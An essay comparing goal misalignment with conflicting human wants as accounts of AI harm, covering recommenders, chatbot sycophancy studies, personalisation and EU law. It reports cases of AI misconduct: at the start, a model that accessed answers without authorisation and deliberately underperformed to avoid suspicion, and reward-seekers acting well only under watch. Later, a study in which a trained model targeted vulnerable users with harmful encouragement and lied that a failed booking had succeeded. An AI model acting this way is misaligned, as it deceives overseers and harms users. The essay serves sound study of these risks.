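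These versions lacked the safety training that companies give models before release, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Breaking a promise in a coding test is also far less serious than a catastrophe, so the larger fear is an extrapolation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system might seek approval only to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, and would have no reason to behave well once nobody could correct it. A reward-seeker might also try to seize control of the scoring. They cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

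### Five differences

| | Goal misalignment | Conflict account |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the fault? | In the objective, or in what the system learned from it | In wants that clash with a person's values or with other people's wants |
| Would perfect obedience remove it? | Yes, if the system obeyed what people meant | No |
| What does greater capability do? | Makes the wrong goal more dangerous and harder to detect | Strengthens whichever want the product serves |
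| How bad could it get? | Possibly extinction, with no way back | Usually gradual and partly reversible, with exceptions |
| What would count against it? | Capable systems that keep to their designers' intentions whatever they believe about grading | Harm that disappears once the system measures wants correctly |

The two accounts differ most clearly over whether an obedient AI would be safe. Schiller and colleagues quote a definition under which an AI assistant acts in line with its user's expectations by choosing actions that won't surprise the user. Such an assistant would never turn against anyone. But it would write a student's essay if asked, and keep choosing running videos for Tom, since anything else would surprise him. An assistant that obeyed people's considered wishes would do better where people had such wishes, but it couldn't settle conflicts between people. In the earlier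 coursework example, each student's AI does what the student asks, and the whole class still ends up worse off.

On the conflict account, it is hard to say in advance whether greater capability helps or harms. A more capable assistant could write the student a more convincing essay, or it could work out that the student would rather learn, and offer to test them on the reading. Which it does depends largely on what the company built it to do, and therefore on what the company can sell.

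Severity is a less reliable way to tell the accounts apart. Engineers can retrain a recommender that has the wrong objective, but they might not be able to retrain a system that could deceive them or resist being switched off. The harms in the conflict account are usually milder. In the screen-time experiment, for example, the change in habits mostly faded within six weeks. But an AI that does what someone asks can also cause a disaster, such as by helping terrorists make biological weapons or authoritarians stay in power. *An immediate danger from AI* sets both of these cases aside.

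Neither account is easy to refute. Good behaviour is weak evidence against goal misalignment, because a reward-seeker also behaves well while a grader is watching. Refuting that account would require tests showing that changing what a model believes about its grader barely changes its behaviour, and that this remains true as models improve. The conflict account would be weakened if platforms found a better measure of what users want and the harm then stopped. Evidence from the Twitter audit is mixed, since ranking by stated preferences reduced only some of the hostility.

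### Why both accounts claim recommenders

There is a good case that X's ranking system had the wrong objective. It gave replies far more weight than likes, and if X's former head of product is right, changing the weights sharply reduced ragebait without any change in the users. The case that a system is faithfully serving users' impulses is stronger for apps that people open willingly, stay on longer than they meant to, and then pay to use less often.

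A single feed can both misjudge what a user wants and show him things he wants but later regrets seeing. Suppose a man regrets 20 of the 60 minutes he spends on an app each day. The platform then switches from ranking by clicks to ranking by what he says he wants to see at that moment. If he now regrets only 8 minutes, bad measurement explained 12 of the original 20. In the other 8, he got what he asked for and later regretted it. Few platforms have published a comparison like this, so the usual split between the two faults is unknown.

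Whether a recommender is misaligned also depends on whose intentions count. If a company wants longer sessions and its feed produces them, the feed is aligned with the company. A user who wanted to check one message and leave would call the same feed misaligned. Calling a recommender misaligned without saying whose intentions it fails to serve can hide an ordinary conflict of interest between a business and its users.

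### One problem or two

One argument for treating the two accounts as one is that the same training produces both kinds of harm. Carroll, Russell and colleagues argue that existing alignment methods can reward chatbots, as well as recommenders, for influencing people's preferences. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a patient's initial preferences would keep encouraging any unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

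The conflict account can also be treated as a case of goal misalignment. If an AI's proper goal is to serve what people would endorse on reflection, then an AI that serves their impulses is pursuing the wrong goal. This works for the man with 8 minutes he regretted, but less well for a student who really doesn't care about learning, since understanding his wishes better would not give the AI a reason to refuse. And when two people's considered wishes conflict, the system has no single intended goal to miss.

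The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper gives a practical reason to consider the two together. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that making recommenders beneficial would require much more progress on inferring what people truly want, rather than what they seem to want, and that the resulting tools and policies could help with more dangerous systems. He adds that researchers who dismiss present-day harms lose allies they need. His essay replies to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worries that companies will use alignment methods to make bland, inoffensive products, and that people annoyed by these products will turn against alignment research.

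Merging the accounts could hide catastrophic risks. If the public came to think of alignment as the problem of addictive apps, a company could offer time limits and topic settings and appear to have solved it. Those features wouldn't fix a model that behaves well only when it predicts that a grader will check its output. A commenter on Casper's essay argues that the people building AI often regard critics of its present harms as scolds, so researchers worried about extinction may have more influence if they keep their distance from those critics.

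People could also overlook everyday risks. A company might show that its assistant follows instructions, tells the truth and accepts correction, and conclude that any remaining harm is the customer's choice. An assistant that passed all those tests could still help someone withdraw from their friends. Researchers can share methods between work on goal misalignment and work on the reshaping of users' values without assuming that solving one problem will solve the other.

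### How training on approval rewards flattery

Personalised AI assistants are a good test because both accounts apply to them. People give them instructions, as in the conflict account, and developers train them with rewards that can go wrong. Researchers call an assistant *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters users too readily.

Because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, chatbots become more likely to give answers that people approve of, whatever the reason for the approval. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side before they know whether the advice helped. Training then reinforces that answer because it pleased them, even if following it meant they never apologized to her.

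One might expect sensible users to outvote the rest. A made-up example shows why they may not. Suppose 2% of users approve of encouragement to do something harmful 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the figures are 10% and 80%. A chatbot can then follow three policies:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---:|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
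| Harmful encouragement only for the 2% | 80.2% |

The best-scoring policy treats the two groups differently. It gains only 1.2 points overall, but training can find it if anything in the conversation reveals who belongs to the 2%.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that already had safety training, let it talk with simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When only 2% did, it learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

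Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulation made vulnerable users easy to target, however, because the researchers had written signs of gullibility into their descriptions. Vulnerable users may be harder to identify in practice, and companies don't train on raw approval alone.

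The same training method produced a case that fits the conflict account in one setting and a case of pure goal misalignment in another. In the first, simulated patients wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and got it, so their own wants helped produce the harm. In the second, a user with no conflicting desires asked the assistant to book a ticket. The booking tool failed, and the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded.

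### What flattering chatbots do to people

Experiments have since tested how flattery affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is and found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

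They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no difference.

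These effects followed a single conversation, and the researchers measured whether participants intended to apologize, not whether they did. It is also hard to tell which chatbot caused the difference. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic replies told participants they were in the wrong, so some of the difference may have arisen because the criticism helped, not because the flattery did harm.

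*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and took no side. In one study of 1,099 people that used this comparison, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result is in tension with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, and suggests that part of the effect they found came from criticism.

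Ibrahim and colleagues found other effects in a longer study of 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and the study found no detectable effect on how understood they felt by others or on their intellectual humility.

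In a further study, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They chose it because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot tended to praise its objectivity. The conflict account would predict this result, but it isn't yet evidence of a conflict within any one person. Participants were asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and someone may want company at one moment and criticism at another without regretting either.

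Objectivity also seems to be a commercial disadvantage in ordinary tasks. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective assistant with a default one and two flattering ones. Users rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47, and they were less satisfied with the objective one. The default assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering ones, so a company that made its default more objective might lose users' approval.

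Some people value a chatbot's agreement with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that some users treated it as an accessible form of therapy and linked its affirming manner to established principles of psychotherapy. Others objected to the flattery. About 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern about it, including fears that constant validation encourages people to cut off relatives.

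### Wanting more and liking less

Stronger evidence of inner conflict comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had only one conversation.

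In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people using the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and that sadness grew over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people go on wanting something they like less and less.

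The comparison is suggestive, but the signs of dependence are mild. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sorry to lose something they would have been able to stop using. Participants were also following a schedule, so the trial can't show how much they would have used the chatbot by choice. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that did examine voluntary use. The assigned chatbot conditions had no significant effect. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

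The trial of warmth does show a flaw in training on ratings from first conversations, which overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later. Developers could correct for this by collecting ratings over several weeks. But if they rewarded the model when users came back, they would reward whatever makes people want to return, even if those people no longer liked the conversations. Recommenders trained over longer horizons have the same problem.

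### One model for everyone or one for each person

Most chatbots learn from the pooled ratings of many people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled ratings will favour directness and serve the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on length, formality and technical detail is poorly served on all three. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15 to 30% better than ordinary ones on one benchmark.

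Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that the ratings used to train a model have typically come from fewer than 100 people working under guidelines that a few developers wrote. Personalisation could give users more power over how a model behaves and serve people whose dialect, culture or disability the default model doesn't account for.

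Personalising AI assistants could also make conflicts within people worse. The conversation history that shows a woman prefers short answers may also show that she gives a thumbs-up whenever the assistant agrees with her about her sister. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues list dependency, reinforced biases and profiling among the risks to individuals, and polarisation among the risks to society. They distinguish between learning from what users deliberately specify and learning from cues in their conversations, and they don't assume that users would endorse the result on reflection.

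So far, the trials give little sign that memory is the main danger. In the warmth trial, giving the model access to a user's earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. In the three-week flattery study, the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, but users still felt increasingly understood by it. A model can apparently flatter people effectively without knowing much about them. But those models weren't retrained on each user's approval, the kind of personalisation that the simulations by Williams and colleagues give most reason to fear.

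Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalisation*, in which users can change a model's style and emphasis but not its basic safety rules. This should prevent a user's preferences from leading a chatbot to help with a theft. Flattery is harder to exclude, because agreement is often a matter of style and emphasis. A sensible boundary might let the woman choose a gentle tone but require the assistant to mention her sister's side of the quarrel.

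### Remedies and European rules

The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the objective is wrong, developers should fix it in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, recommends checking models for reward-seeking during training and not only after release. Penalising bad behaviour alone may fail, because the model may learn only what the grader penalises. If the conflict is within people, better remedies are limits that they set in advance, defaults that favour their considered wishes, and rules that bind everyone where people who held back alone would be at a disadvantage, such as an enforceable ban on AI-written coursework. Flattery needs both kinds of remedy, since developers can stop rewarding it and users may still ask for it.

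EU law contains elements of both accounts. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if it isn't their purpose, so it could apply to a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, which is close to goal misalignment. The Act also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but this wouldn't obviously cover the gullible adults in the simulations.

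The Digital Services Act is closer to the conflict account, since it lets users of the largest platforms choose a feed without profiling. This makes sense if some people would choose a different feed on reflection. This option doesn't change what the profiling-based feed is optimised for when people keep it, although the Act separately requires those platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society.

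On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would go further. It is not yet law, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position. The proposal would ban "dark patterns", which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes as tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says it would also give users an off switch for addictive features. Banning tricks implies that the company is at fault, whereas offering an off switch implies that people may want protection from their own impulses, much like the time limits in the screen-time experiment.

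Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope, its coherence and whether it can protect people effectively. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. She objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Her objection is strongest for features that are on by default, because an off switch then mainly helps people who have already decided to cut down.
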